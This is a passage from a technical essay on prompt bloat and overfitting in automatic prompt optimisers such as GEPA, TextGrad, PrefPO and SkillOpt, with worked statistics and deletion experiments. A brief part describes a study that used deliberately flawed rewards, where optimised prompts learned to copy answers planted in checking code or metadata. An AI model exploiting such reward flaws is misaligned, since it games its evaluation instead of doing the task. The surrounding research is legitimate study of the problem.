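They estimate how long a search would take to come across every pattern by treating it as a coupon-collector problem. The name comes from the question of how many packets a person must buy to complete a set when each packet contains a random coupon. Suppose there are n errors in K patterns, the rarest pattern has n_min errors, and the proposer reads m randomly drawn errors per round. The chance that a single draw misses the rarest pattern is 1 − n_min/n. After T rounds, the chance of having missed it every time is at most e^(−m·T·n_min/n), and the chance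 of having missed at least one of the K patterns is at most K times that. To keep this below δ, it is enough to run

T = n · ln(K/δ) / (m · n_min)

rounds. Liu and colleagues take 20 errors in five patterns, with two errors in the rarest, three errors per round and δ = 0.05. This gives 20 × 4.6 / 6, or about 15 rounds for a 95 per cent chance of seeing everything.

The formula gives a sufficient number of rounds, not the minimum. Under the same assumptions, an exact calculation gives 10 to 14 rounds, depending on how the other 18 errors are divided among the patterns. But GEPA draws three tasks per round, not three errors, and the task model gets some of them right. Liu and colleagues gave each optimiser 70 training examples. If 20 of them were errors, the formula with n = 70 gives about 54 rounds. A search that shuffled the examples and worked through them in order would cover all 70 in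 24 rounds.

The estimate also assumes that the errors stay the same throughout the search, although every accepted revision changes them, and that the proposer can recognise a pattern from one example. So 15 isn't a reliable figure for any real search. But it is reasonable to conclude that a proposer working from small batches will write many of its rules before it has seen every kind of error.

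It is less clear that seeing only some of the errors explains the growth. When Liu and colleagues gave GEPA their analysis of all the errors and changed nothing else, its average prompt shrank only from 1,878 to 1,843 characters. A proposer given every error can still write a separate rule for each.

Decagon, which sells AI customer-service agents, had a seemingly opposite problem. Its *optimizing gepa for production* reports that searches with 500 examples produced bloated prompts because the proposer encountered more distinct failures over the many rounds and tried to address them all. Decagon got its best results with 20 to 100 examples, though it notes that this is partly specific to its task. The two accounts are consistent if prompt length depends on how many separate times the proposer writes a patch. Small batches spread the same errors over more rounds, and a larger training set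 supplies more unusual errors to patch.

### How useless edits pass the test

GEPA requires each revision to raise the score on three training tasks, in order to filter out useless ones. But a useless revision can pass by chance, because three tasks are very few and a task model that chooses its words partly at random may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next.

Suppose the task model succeeds on any task 70 per cent of the time, an edit has no effect at all, and the two runs are independent. The chances of getting zero, one, two or three tasks right are then 2.7, 18.9, 44.1 and 34.3 per cent under either prompt. The two totals tie with probability

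0.027² + 0.189² + 0.441² + 0.343² ≈ 0.349

The remaining 65.1 per cent splits evenly between the two prompts because they are equally good, so the useless edit beats its parent about 33 per cent of the time. With ten such edits, the chance that at least one beats its parent is about 98 per cent.

A larger share of useless edits passes if the search skips batches that the old prompt answered perfectly, which would make sense because those batches contain no failures for the proposer to read. In the remaining batches, the old prompt scored slightly worse than usual by chance, so the new one beats it about 50 per cent of the time. Users can also relax the test with an option that accepts ties, according to the *acceptance criterion* page of GEPA's documentation. With ties accepted and no batches skipped, 67 per cent of useless edits would pass.

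A larger batch doesn't solve this. The table gives the approximate chance that an edit passes GEPA's default test when the old prompt succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks.

| Success rate with the edit | Batch of 3 tasks | Batch of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (harmful) | 28% | 29% |
| 70% (no effect) | 33% | 44% |
| 75% (helpful) | 37% | 61% |

With three tasks, the test barely distinguishes helpful edits from harmful ones. With 30, it accepts far more of the helpful edits but also more of the useless ones, because two equally good prompts tie less often and the edited one wins closer to half the time.

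This depends on the two runs being independent. If the task model always gives the same answer to the same text, and an edit changes none of the answers, the totals tie and GEPA's default rule rejects the edit every time. Real task models usually fall in between, because some questions are easy and others are too hard. Suppose the model always gets 60 per cent of the questions right, always gets 20 per cent wrong, and has an even chance on the rest. Its average is still 70 per cent, but a useless edit now passes only about 13 per cent of the time.

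Agrawal and colleagues' searches had some randomness because they ran Qwen3 8B at a sampling temperature of 0.6 and GPT-4.1 Mini at 1.0. Liu and colleagues ran their task models at 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Even at 0, an edit that doesn't help on average can change individual answers, because models react to small differences in wording. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting changes alone made a large difference to accuracy. A pointless rephrasing passes if it happens to correct one answer in the batch and spoils none.

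The rollout counts in Agrawal and colleagues' paper allow a rough check on these figures. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA used 1,643 training runs across four benchmarks to reach its best prompts. Each round takes six runs, three with each prompt, so that is about 274 rounds. The number of validation runs implies that GEPA scored 59 prompts on the full validation sets. Four of those prompts were starting prompts, so it accepted about 55 revisions. That is about one revision in five, lower than the rate at which useless edits would pass if the runs were independent. Either the model's answers to the same question were fairly consistent from run to run, or many revisions did harm. The 33 per cent figure is therefore probably too high for these searches.

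Apart from chance, GEPA can accept useless text because it tests each revision as a whole. If the proposer adds five rules at once and one of them corrects an answer, the batch score rises and all five enter the pool. Later revisions then inherit the other four, and the proposer gets no information about which rule helped.

The batch test passes useless deletions as often as useless additions, so it doesn't itself favour long prompts. But if nine out of ten of the proposer's changes add text, nine out of ten useless changes that pass will add text too. The search returns an accepted prompt only if it also does well on the validation set, although those scores are noisy too.

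### Bloat in genetic programming

Computer scientists ran into a similar problem decades before language models, in a technique called genetic programming. The search starts with random computer programs and scores each one on a task. It then copies the better programs and changes the copies at random, either by swapping pieces between two programs (crossover) or by replacing a piece with new code (mutation). After enough rounds, some programs may do the task well.

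The programs also tend to get much longer, and often keep growing well after they have stopped improving. Much of the added code does nothing, such as computing x + (y − y) instead of x. Researchers named this growth bloat, which is where the term "prompt bloat" comes from.

Langdon and Poli studied why evolved programs tend to grow in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), using a standard exercise in which programs guide a simulated ant along a winding trail of food. They compared runs in which better programs had more offspring with runs in which the score made no difference, and found that selection by score caused the tendency to grow.

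Programs grew longer even though the score didn't reward length. Langdon and Poli's explanation is that the search finds real improvements early in a run, but later these become rare and most changes to a good program make it worse. The offspring that survive are then mostly those that do just as well as their parents. Many more long programs than short ones have the same behaviour, so a search with no preference about length will find long ones more often. Langdon and Poli argued that this should happen in any search that has a fixed scoring rule and lets solutions vary in length.

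Prompts meet both conditions. For every 200-token prompt that sorts the shop's mail with 75 per cent accuracy, a great many 800-token prompts do the same, including the original with 600 tokens of harmless advice added. But the argument is about searches that sample programs without much foresight, and a language model doesn't write prompts that way.

### Price's equation

An equation from evolutionary biology helps to separate the effect of selection from the effect of the edits. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. For prompts, let z be the length of a prompt, w the number of accepted revisions that descend directly from it, and δ the average difference in length between those revisions and the prompt itself. A bar over a letter means the average over all the parents. The change in average length is then

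Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · δ) / w̄

The first term is the effect of selection. Its covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if longer prompts have more offspring than shorter ones, negative if they have fewer, and zero if length and number of offspring are unrelated. The second term is the effect of the edits, measured as the average number of tokens an edit adds, with each prompt's edits weighted by its number of offspring.

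Poli and McPhee applied the equation to program size in *Parsimony Pressure Made Easy* (2008). They analysed a common kind of crossover in which two programs swap randomly chosen pieces. This leaves the average size unchanged, because one program gains what the other loses. The second term is therefore zero, and the expected change in size depends only on the covariance between size and score. They used this result to calculate how large a penalty on length would stop the growth.

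For prompts, the second term usually isn't zero. In an invented example, four prompts have 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, and each edit adds 80 tokens. Their average length is 500 tokens and their average score is 0.72.

| Length in tokens | Score | Length minus average | Score minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.70 | −300 | −0.02 | 6 |
| 400 | 0.72 | −100 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.71 | 100 | −0.01 | −1 |
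| 800 | 0.75 | 300 | 0.03 | 9 |

If each prompt has offspring in proportion to its score, the covariance is the average of the last column, 3.5. Dividing by the average score of 0.72 gives 4.9, so selection adds about 5 tokens and the edits add 80. Selection accounts for only about 6 per cent of the total growth of about 85 tokens, even though the longest prompt has the best score.

Stricter selection adds much more length. If only the top-scoring prompt produces offspring, the average parent length rises from 500 to 800 tokens, so selection adds 300 tokens and the edits add 80, for a total of 380. GEPA's weighted random choice of parents falls between these two cases. If the four prompts had a 10, 20, 20 and 50 per cent chance of being chosen, selection would add 120 tokens.

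Selection can also shorten prompts. If the 400-token and 800-token prompts swapped scores and only the best one had offspring, selection would lower the average length by 100 tokens, for a net drop of 20 even though every edit added 80. The effect of selection depends on whether the longer prompts in the pool score better, and may differ between tasks.

Strict selection also stops adding length once all the prompts are equally long. When every prompt in a generation descends from the 800-token winner and has 880 tokens, selection adds nothing in the next round, but the edits add another 80 tokens. After ten rounds like this, the edits would have added 800 tokens and selection 300. An optimiser that repeatedly revises a single prompt, such as ReAPO or TextGrad, has only one parent each round, so the selection term is always zero and all the growth comes from the edits that the optimiser accepts.

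The acceptance test affects the second term too, because only accepted revisions count as offspring. Suppose 80 per cent of proposals add 125 tokens and 20 per cent cut 100, so the average proposal adds 80 tokens. If additions and cuts pass equally often, the average accepted edit also adds 80. But suppose every addition raises the success rate from 70 to 75 per cent and every cut lowers it to 65 per cent. With a batch of three, 37 per cent of additions and 28 per cent of cuts pass, and the average accepted edit adds about 89 tokens. Most of the growth still comes from the mix of edits proposed, even though every addition in this example is an improvement.

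### How language-model edits differ from random changes

In the genetic programming that Poli and McPhee studied, the changes don't tend to make programs longer or shorter, and the growth comes from selection. In prompt searches, the growth probably comes mostly from the edits, because the proposer is given a description of a failure and adds a sentence to prevent it from happening again. A search can therefore lengthen its prompts even if the score has no relation to length and every prompt in the pool is equally likely to be a parent.

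The proposer's edits are also much better than random ones. Most random changes to a working program damage it, which is why Langdon and Poli's searches spent so long among programs that only equalled their parents. A proposer that has read the right answers can often find a real improvement, so early in a search, longer prompts may be better rather than bloated. The comparison with genetic programming fits better later, when the proposer has dealt with the common errors and the remaining failures are rare cases or mislabelled examples.

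Useless instructions also differ from useless code in that they can affect the output. Adding y − y to a program never changes what it returns, but a useless rule can distract the task model, so removing it can improve accuracy. Some genetic programming researchers proposed that inert code spreads because it protects programs from random changes, which are less likely to hit something important if most of the code does nothing. That explanation is weak for prompts because a proposer chooses which sentences to edit.

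The searches also differ in scale. A genetic-programming run typically scores thousands of programs, while in each of Agrawal and colleagues' searches with Qwen3 8B, GEPA scored between 2 and 21 prompts on the full validation set before it reached its best one. A weak tendency that is clear over thousands of programs could easily go undetected among 20 prompts, but an average addition of 80 tokens per edit would still be obvious after ten revisions.

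Finally, a proposer can follow a request to be brief. A language model can recognise that two rules do the same job and merge them, which random mutation can't do with pieces of code. Liu and colleagues ask their model to do this in one step of their method. The tendency to add rules therefore depends partly on the proposer's instructions, which a designer can revise without changing how prompts are scored.

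## How much prompts grow, and how much of the text matters

If a proposer responds to most failures by adding a rule, optimised prompts should end up much longer than the prompts they started from. Published measurements mostly show this, with growth ranging from about twofold to about fifteenfold. A few researchers have taken optimised prompts apart to test whether the added text has any effect.

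### Growth from the starting prompt

The largest figure comes from *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026), which compares its own optimiser with TextGrad. PrefPO keeps a pool of prompts and draws two each round. A language model compares their outputs against written criteria, picks the better one and explains what was wrong with the other. Another call uses that explanation to rewrite the losing prompt, and the rewrite joins the pool.

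The comparison used IFEval, a benchmark of requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a summary of at least 300 words. Singhal and colleagues kept the 148 of its 541 requests that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 tries. Each request is itself the prompt, so each optimiser ran a separate 15-round search on every request, with GPT-5 writing the revisions. Each search returned the first version that passed all 20 runs or, if none did, the version with the highest pass rate, regardless of length.

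| Optimiser | Average length, as a multiple of the original | Requests passed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 ± 10.8 | 84.5% |
| PrefPO-Elo | 6.4 ± 4.2 | 81.1% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 ± 3.4 | 82.4% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 ± 0.8 | 75.7% |

In PrefPO-Minimal, the proposer is instructed to change as little as possible. PrefPO-Elo always picks the two prompts with the best record in earlier comparisons, instead of picking at random.

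TextGrad's prompts were about three times as long as PrefPO's, but it passed only three more requests (125 against 122), which is well within the margin of error. For one request, TextGrad wrote 4,002 characters, PrefPO 350 and PrefPO-Minimal 302, and all three versions passed every time. So most of TextGrad's extra length over PrefPO made no difference that this test could detect. But PrefPO-Minimal passed ten fewer requests than PrefPO, so some of the text it left out may have been useful, although the margins of error overlap there too.

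Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO's prompts grow less because it rewrites only the losing prompt, so changes build on one another less than when an optimiser keeps revising a single prompt. PrefPO-Elo keeps returning to the prompts with the best record, which are often products of earlier rewrites, and its prompts grew more than those of the standard version. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the lengths vary so much from request to request.

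The figure of 14.7 is an average over all the prompts in each search's final pool, not over the prompts that the searches returned. A search that returns the first perfect version may return an early and fairly short one. The requests also start short. A request of 270 characters that grows to 14.7 times its length reaches about 4,000 characters, or perhaps 1,000 tokens, which is long for a single request but ordinary for the instructions of a deployed system.

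Singhal and colleagues also ran the optimisers on nine tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Each search produced one prompt for a whole task and could use 50 labelled examples. TextGrad's prompts reached about 10,000 characters on some tasks, but its average accuracy was the lowest of the four optimisers, at 85.0 per cent. GEPA averaged 87.0, MIPROv2 87.3 and PrefPO 87.5. The differences on single tasks are mostly too small to rank the methods, but they provide no evidence that the longest prompts were the best.

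On the same tasks, repeated text made up as much as 34 per cent of MIPROv2's prompts, compared with 1.4 per cent for PrefPO. The measure counts three-word sequences that occur more than once. MIPROv2 puts worked examples into its prompts, which often share headings and stock phrases, so the repeated text is not necessarily useless. MIPROv2 had the second-highest average accuracy of the four.

### A prompt that doubled

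Pandey, Ye and Li (*Beyond the Answer*, 2026) found much less growth with a simplified version of GEPA. They optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on algebra theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The final prompts were often about twice as long as the initial ones.

Much of the new text was specialist advice. Later algebra prompts recommended Eisenstein's criterion, a test that shows certain polynomials can't be factored, warned about common Lean formatting mistakes, and added a procedure for theorems that turn out to be false. Pandey and colleagues describe this as a move from stating the task to coaching the model through it, and they read the growth as a sign that "detailed prompting is likely required to unlock better reasoning".

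The scores are consistent with that reading but don't establish it. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 91.7 to 100 per cent on algebra and from 88.9 to 94.4 per cent on GPQA. All the scores in the paper are multiples of 1/36, which suggests that each test had 36 questions, so the gains are probably three questions on algebra and two on GPQA. A hand-written prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning came within one question of the optimised prompt on algebra. Length and accuracy also rose together during the same search, and nobody removed the new text to see whether accuracy would fall.

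The same prompts had uneven effects on other models. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 50.0 to 61.1 per cent on algebra, and GLM 5 gained about one question on each test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same with the final prompts as with the initial ones on both tests, so the text added by the search had no measurable benefit for that model. Whether a sentence is useful therefore depends on the model, and a team that moves an optimised prompt to a new model may carry over text that doesn't help.

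A growth ratio is a poor measure of waste because it depends on the length of the starting prompt. Adding one useful paragraph to "Answer the question" multiplies its length many times, while a page of advice could merely double in length by gaining text that has no effect. Pandey and colleagues' searches began with prompts that already contained a proof strategy and a list of mathematical tricks, which may be why their ratio was so much lower than TextGrad's.

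### What happens when input tokens are free

The studies above show that prompts grew, but not how much of the growth was due to the scoring rule. An experiment by Büssing and colleagues comes closest to a causal test. Their optimiser normally scores each prompt on accuracy and token cost. They set the price of input tokens, output tokens or both to zero and reran the search with the same task model, Qwen3-30B, and the same budget.

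The experiments used GSM8K's maths problems and Subj, where the model decides whether a sentence is subjective or objective. The table gives the change in average tokens per call compared with a search that penalises the length of both instructions and reasoning. Each figure comes from three runs, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across those runs.

| Task | Free tokens | Change in input | Change in output |
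|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Input | +125% ± 48 | −6% ± 1 |
| GSM8K | Output | +6% ± 9 | +1% ± 2 |
| GSM8K | Both | +113% ± 27 | −5% ± 1 |
| Subj | Input | +225% ± 38 | 0% ± 14 |
| Subj | Output | +5% ± 14 | +41% ± 46 |
| Subj | Both | +243% ± 36 | +10% ± 7 |

When the score did not penalize input tokens, each call used more than twice as many of them on GSM8K and more than three times as many on Subj. The increase was large compared with the variation between runs and appeared whether or not the score penalized output tokens. Since only the input penalty changed, it is reasonable to conclude that leaving input out of the score made the prompts longer.

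Output length changed much less than prompt length. When output length was not penalised, it hardly changed on GSM8K. On Subj it rose by 41 per cent on average, but the spread across the three runs was larger than the rise, so one or two runs may account for it. Büssing and colleagues point out that the optimiser writes the prompt but can influence the answers only indirectly.

Input tokens include the question as well as the prompt. The search doesn't change the question, so the prompts alone must have grown by a larger percentage than the table shows. If an average call used 200 input tokens, 80 of them for the question, a 125 per cent increase would bring the total to 450, and the prompt would have grown from 120 tokens to 370, or about three times its original length.

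The comparison, however, is with a search that looks for cheap prompts, not with prompts a person wrote. That search returns a range of prompts, some of which give up accuracy to save money, so the gap probably looks wider than it would between the most accurate prompt from each search. The optimiser can also add worked examples, which each take more room than a typical rule. The experiment therefore shows that prompts grow longer when input is free, but not that the added text consists of special-case rules.

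It is also unclear whether the extra text was worth having. The paper's main quality measure, where lower is better, rose from 0.340 to 0.434 on GSM8K and from 0.106 to 0.210 on Subj when input was free. But that measure combines accuracy with cost at the normal prices, so it would get worse for any prompt that was much longer and only slightly more accurate. With both prices at zero, the optimiser was among the most accurate that Büssing and colleagues tested, which suggests that the longer prompts did not greatly harm accuracy.

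### Which part of a long prompt did the work

The most direct way to find out what a passage does is to remove it. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* with a prompt for Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles in which people accuse one another of lying. The model must work out whether each of three people tells the truth, or answer "unknown" when the clues don't settle the matter.

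Melcer and colleagues picked a prompt that had scored unusually well with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had about 80 lines in eight sections. Its instructions included keeping a table of who was lying, drawing a graph of the statements, building small truth tables, checking every deduction and finishing with a clear summary. For each section, they made one version of the prompt without it and one with only that section. They ran each version five times on the test puzzles.

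Only the third section affected accuracy. It told the model never to accept "unknown" too early, because "these puzzles are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers". That statement is false, but it helped because the model answered "unknown" far too often and was usually wrong when it did. Nearly forbidding that answer made the model miss a few puzzles it had solved before, but solve many more that it had missed.

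Melcer and colleagues traced the false statement to an earlier round, in which a second language model judged the answers instead of comparing them with the answer key. It marked an answer wrong for saying "unknown" about three people, although one of the three really could not be determined. The proposer turned this mistaken criticism into a rule. Searches that used the answer key usually produced a softer and more accurate instruction to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". The model often followed this instruction only in part and gave up early, so those prompts scored lower.

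Most of the other advice describes things that a capable model probably does without being asked when it solves a logic puzzle. Five runs per version can't rule out small effects, though, and removing one section at a time can make an essential instruction look useless if two sections contain it, because removing either one changes nothing. This prompt did repeat an instruction, since the seventh section and the closing lines also warned against "unknown". Testing each section alone helps, because a duplicated instruction will show its effect in both places.

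Melcer and colleagues studied the same question by giving the proposer wrong answers to learn from. Accuracy did not drop significantly on Web of Lies, GPQA or a set of arithmetic problems with invented operators, although it should have dropped clearly if most of the gain came from rules drawn from particular examples. On GPQA and the arithmetic problems, asking a model to improve the prompt without any examples also raised accuracy. The researchers argue that optimisation helps mostly by improving the format of the answer and adding general advice, such as to reason step by step, and seldom by drawing lessons from individual questions.

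That finding may not extend to tasks with private conventions. A model can solve a logic puzzle from the puzzle itself, but it has to be told that a particular shop files exchanges under "other". If the shop's training messages had the wrong labels, the proposer would probably write the wrong conventions into the prompt and the model would follow them.

### Deleting text after the search

Biddulph and Carroll removed text more thoroughly. After GEPA had finished, they had Gemini 3 Pro mark every part of the prompt that could come out, from whole paragraphs down to single clauses. In each of 20 rounds, the model proposed five combinations of parts to delete, then received the shortened prompts' scores on 100 validation tasks before proposing the next five. This produced about 100 shortened prompts in all. The result was a set of prompts for which no other version was both shorter and higher-scoring.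 Because the method deletes parts in combination, it can find a pair of duplicates and remove one or both.

For each of their eight highest-scoring prompts, Biddulph and Carroll print the shortest version that kept at least 90 per cent of the original reward. The table shows four of them.

| Task | Length in characters | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, with an answer planted in checking code | 742 → 208 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
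| Multiple choice, with an answer planted in metadata | 719 → 370 | 0.89 → 0.83 |
| Replies to users with delusional ideas | 3,537 → 1,927 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| Word chains | 1,787 → 663 | 0.63 → 0.65 |

The eight shortened prompts were 28 to 54 per cent of their original length, and their total length fell from 10,742 characters to 4,645. With a stricter limit, prompts in all three kinds of task could still lose more than half their length and keep at least 95 per cent of the reward.

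The deletions show what the search had added unnecessarily. The second prompt in the table required answers in the form "Answer: X" and gave two correct examples and three incorrect ones. It also included an instruction to solve questions carefully when they came without a planted answer, which the model would do anyway. Deletion removed all of this except the basic format rule and a warning not to give the letter alone. The word-chain prompt scored slightly higher after losing its explanation of the scoring, most of its list of useful linking words, and its advice to prefer short chains.

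The proposer wrote all this text even though Biddulph and Carroll had told it that "all else being equal, shorter instructions are better" and that it could remove parts that didn't seem broadly useful. This request may well have kept the prompts shorter than they would otherwise have been, but there was no comparison without it. Even with the request, the proposer wrote prompts that could be cut by half with little loss in performance.

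Biddulph and Carroll deliberately used flawed rewards in these tasks to see whether prompts would reveal the exploits that a search had found. A trick such as "copy the planted answer" takes one sentence to state, so these prompts may be easier to shorten than prompts for tasks that need a lot of knowledge. The longest prompt, which had to describe two kinds of user and a different way of answering each, kept the largest share of its text when shortened.

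A shortened prompt that keeps 95 per cent of the reward still performs worse than the original. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt has an accuracy of 80 per cent and a 450-token version has an accuracy of 76 per cent. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, the short version saves $4.40 per 1,000 calls but gets 40 more answers wrong. The longer prompt therefore costs 11 cents for each additional correct answer, which most users would consider a good price. Only the cuts that left the reward unchanged or improved it clearly removed bloat.

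### The case for long prompts

According to GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the optimiser isn't designed to keep prompts short. Its prompts are often longer than those that people write, "and that's the point", because the search handles a level of detail that nobody should have to adjust by hand.

A prompt may need to be long because it has to supply facts that the task model can't otherwise know, and independent facts can't be compressed very far. If the shop has 30 conventions that don't follow from one another, the prompt needs about 30 clauses. A shorter prompt would leave some of them out, and the model would get those cases wrong. The 11-cent calculation above also shows that input is cheap enough for a small gain in accuracy to pay for a lot of text, especially when the provider stores the prompt between calls.

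Optimised instructions can still be shorter than prompts that rely on worked examples or that people write by hand. GEPA's developers say that its prompts are more effective than those of leading optimisers that add worked examples, and up to nine times shorter. When Singhal and colleagues started PrefPO from prompts full of worked examples, the optimised prompts often contained none, which suggests that the proposer had turned the examples into explicit instructions. One team working on a recommender system ended up with an optimised prompt a third as long as its best hand-written one.

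These comparisons show that a search for accuracy doesn't always produce the longest prompt available, but they don't show that all the text it produces is needed. A prompt of 1,000 tokens can be nine times shorter than a prompt of 9,000 and still contain 500 unnecessary tokens. Figures given as "up to" also describe the most favourable case, not the usual one. Hand-written prompts may be long for the same reason as optimised ones, because people also add a sentence after each failure and seldom remove any.

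GEPA's developers also say that bloat tends to correct itself. Early prompts often contain details from the first training examples, but later prompts use general rules and are more concise. However, Pandey and colleagues found that prompts grew during the search in their simplified version of GEPA, and one of GEPA's own final prompts still contained a sample query about Madeira. Merging rules raises the score only if the merged rule gets more answers right.

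Someone has to check the prompt before using it, change it when the shop's policy changes and find the faulty line when something goes wrong, so the claim that nobody needs to handle the text by hand is probably the weakest part of the case. In a study by Singhal and colleagues, 16 researchers and engineers at Distyl AI, which developed PrefPO, rated optimised prompts for readability, clarity of specification and ease of maintenance. PrefPO's prompts averaged 3.5 out of 6 and TextGrad's 2.6. The raters agreed only weakly and judged just ten prompts from each optimiser, so the numbers are rough, but the difference is in the expected direction. Biddulph and Carroll shortened their prompts for a related reason. When half the instructions have no effect, a reader looking for one that causes bad behaviour can't easily tell which ones matter.

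### Telling useful detail from bloat

Length alone doesn't separate useful detail from bloat, and neither does the growth ratio, the amount of repetition or even the truth of what the prompt says. The test is what happens on new tasks when the text is gone. Let p∖s be the prompt p without passage s. With accuracy A, cost C and the value v of a correct answer as before, the passage is worth keeping if

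v · [A(p) − A(p∖s)] > C(p) − C(p∖s)

If the difference in accuracy is zero or negative, the passage is bloat for every user. If the difference is positive but small, whether the passage is worth keeping depends on v.

A short rule needs to correct very few messages to pay for itself. At $8 per million tokens, a 50-token rule costs 40 cents per 1,000 calls. If a correct label is worth $1 to the shop, the rule breaks even by correcting four messages in 10,000. If the provider stores the prompt and charges $0.20 per million tokens, one message in 100,000 is enough. A rule that also makes each answer ten tokens longer costs another 40 cents per 1,000 calls, because output tokens are more expensive, and must correct another four messages in 10,000 to cover that.

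Such small effects are almost impossible to measure. If a rule matters for four messages in 10,000, a test set of 300 messages has an 89 per cent chance of containing none of them. Deleting the rule would then change nothing, and a worthwhile rule would look like bloat. Deletion experiments, including Biddulph and Carroll's, which used 100 validation tasks, can therefore show that a passage has no effect on common cases, but not that it has no effect on rare ones.

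Testing rules in groups helps. Thirty doubtful rules of 50 tokens each cost $12 per 1,000 calls, so if a correct label is worth $1, together they must raise accuracy by at least 1.2 points to be worth keeping. If removing them changes about 5 per cent of the answers, a test on 2,500 messages can measure the difference with a standard error of about 0.45 points, precise enough to be useful. If accuracy doesn't fall, the shop can drop all thirty and restore the few it has another reason to keep.

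That other reason is usually knowledge of the task. The rule that exchanges count as "other" gives the model a fact about the shop, and someone who knows the shop can confirm that it is true and that customers do ask for exchanges. An instruction to read each message carefully gives the model no new information. A rule about a rare but serious mistake, such as mislabelling a report of a dangerous product, can be worth keeping even if no message in the test set requires it.

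## Rules that fit the sample and not the task

Suppose the shop's validation set happens to contain several complaints about broken lamps. A search could add a rule about lamps, score higher and return a longer prompt that does no better on next month's mail. This is overfitting to the sample, not an error in the proxy, because the score measures correct labels, which are what the shop wants.

A prompt search can overfit in two ways. If it compares many prompts on few questions, it tends to pick one that scored well by chance. If its proposer reads particular examples, it may write rules that apply only to those examples.

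### How much gain to expect from luck

Suppose that k candidate prompts are all exactly as good as the original. For each validation question, subtract the original's score from the candidate's, and let σ be the standard deviation of these differences. A candidate's average gain over n questions then varies around zero with a standard deviation of s = σ/√n, known as the standard error. The search keeps the largest of the k average gains, G. If the gains are roughly normally distributed, then for any positive t

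e^(t·E[G]) ≤ E[e^(t·G)] ≤ k · e^(t²s²/2)

The left inequality holds because the exponential function is convex. The right one holds because e^(t·G) can't exceed the sum of the same quantity over all k candidates, and each term in that sum averages e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[G] ≤ (ln k)/t + t·s²/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 ln k)/s, so

E[G] ≤ (σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises this limit by only 41 per cent, but halving it takes four times as many questions. The limit is often used to estimate the gain from luck, though it is too high when the number of candidates, k, is small. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four candidates √(2 ln k) is 1.67, while the exact value for independent candidates is 1.03.

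### A gain smaller than the noise

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to their own searches. They ran two optimisers on two open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

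With DeepSeek on HotpotQA, GEPA scored nine candidate prompts on 100 validation questions. The score combined answer quality with correct formatting and whether the call succeeded, and its σ was 0.181. The formula gives 0.0181 × 2.10, or about 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points on validation and then scored 0.8 points below the original on 500 test questions, a loss too small to distinguish from zero.

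As a check that doesn't assume a normal distribution, Giummarra and colleagues simulated 20,000 searches in which no candidate was truly better than the original. The median gain from luck was 2.6 points, so such a search would usually report more than GEPA's gain of 1.3. In the real search, most candidates scored well below the original, so fewer than nine were serious contenders and the allowance for luck should probably be smaller. But the standard error for a single candidate is 1.8 points, so a gain of 1.3 would be weak evidence even without any selection.

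The search replaced a 13-word prompt with one several hundred words long, which produced no measurable gain on new questions. The new prompt included worked examples about a shopping mall and the Bay of Fundy, and a rule to answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" rather than just "8,211" when the passage used that wording.

### Validation gains that reversed

The other optimiser, SkillOpt, edits a document of advice that the task model reads before each question. It keeps an edit only if the score on a selection set, which serves as a validation set, strictly improves. The table shows the results of the four DeepSeek searches, in points on the score that each search optimised.

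| Search | Validation gain | Median gain from luck | Test change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

On HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted one edit out of 20. That edit told the model to keep any phrase that the passage attached to a number or a name, which made answers longer and less like the reference answers. The score was F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers. With 100 selection questions and a σ of 0.323, the standard error was 3.2 points. An edit that really lowers the score by 6.2 points would look like an improvement less than 3 per cent of the time, but a search that tried 20 such edits would accept at least one about 43 per cent of the time. The rule about attached phrases may not be the whole cause, since GEPA's prompt contained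 a similar rule and did no measurable harm.

With Qwen on HotpotQA, GEPA found nothing better than the 13-word prompt and returned it unchanged. SkillOpt again accepted one edit out of 20. Its F1 rose from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection set but fell from 0.8215 to 0.7893 on the test set.

Luck in the draw of questions probably can't explain a gain of 15.6 points, since the formula allows only about 8 with the same σ as DeepSeek's. The original prompt also scored 20 points lower on the selection questions than on the test questions, far more than chance would normally produce, so something about the selection runs was probably different. The revised document included instructions to answer immediately and never return an empty response, which suggests that the model may often have returned nothing during selection. If so, the edit fixed a problem that hardly arose in the test, and running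 more questions under the same conditions wouldn't have exposed this.

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 did carry over to 250 test problems, where accuracy rose from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent with DeepSeek and from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent with Qwen. DeepSeek's validation gain had also been larger than 95 per cent of the gains that luck produced in simulation. Much of the new text was about how to finish and format an answer, which matters on every problem. SkillOpt with Qwen gained 6.0 points on the selection set but only 3.6 on the test set, and the test gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

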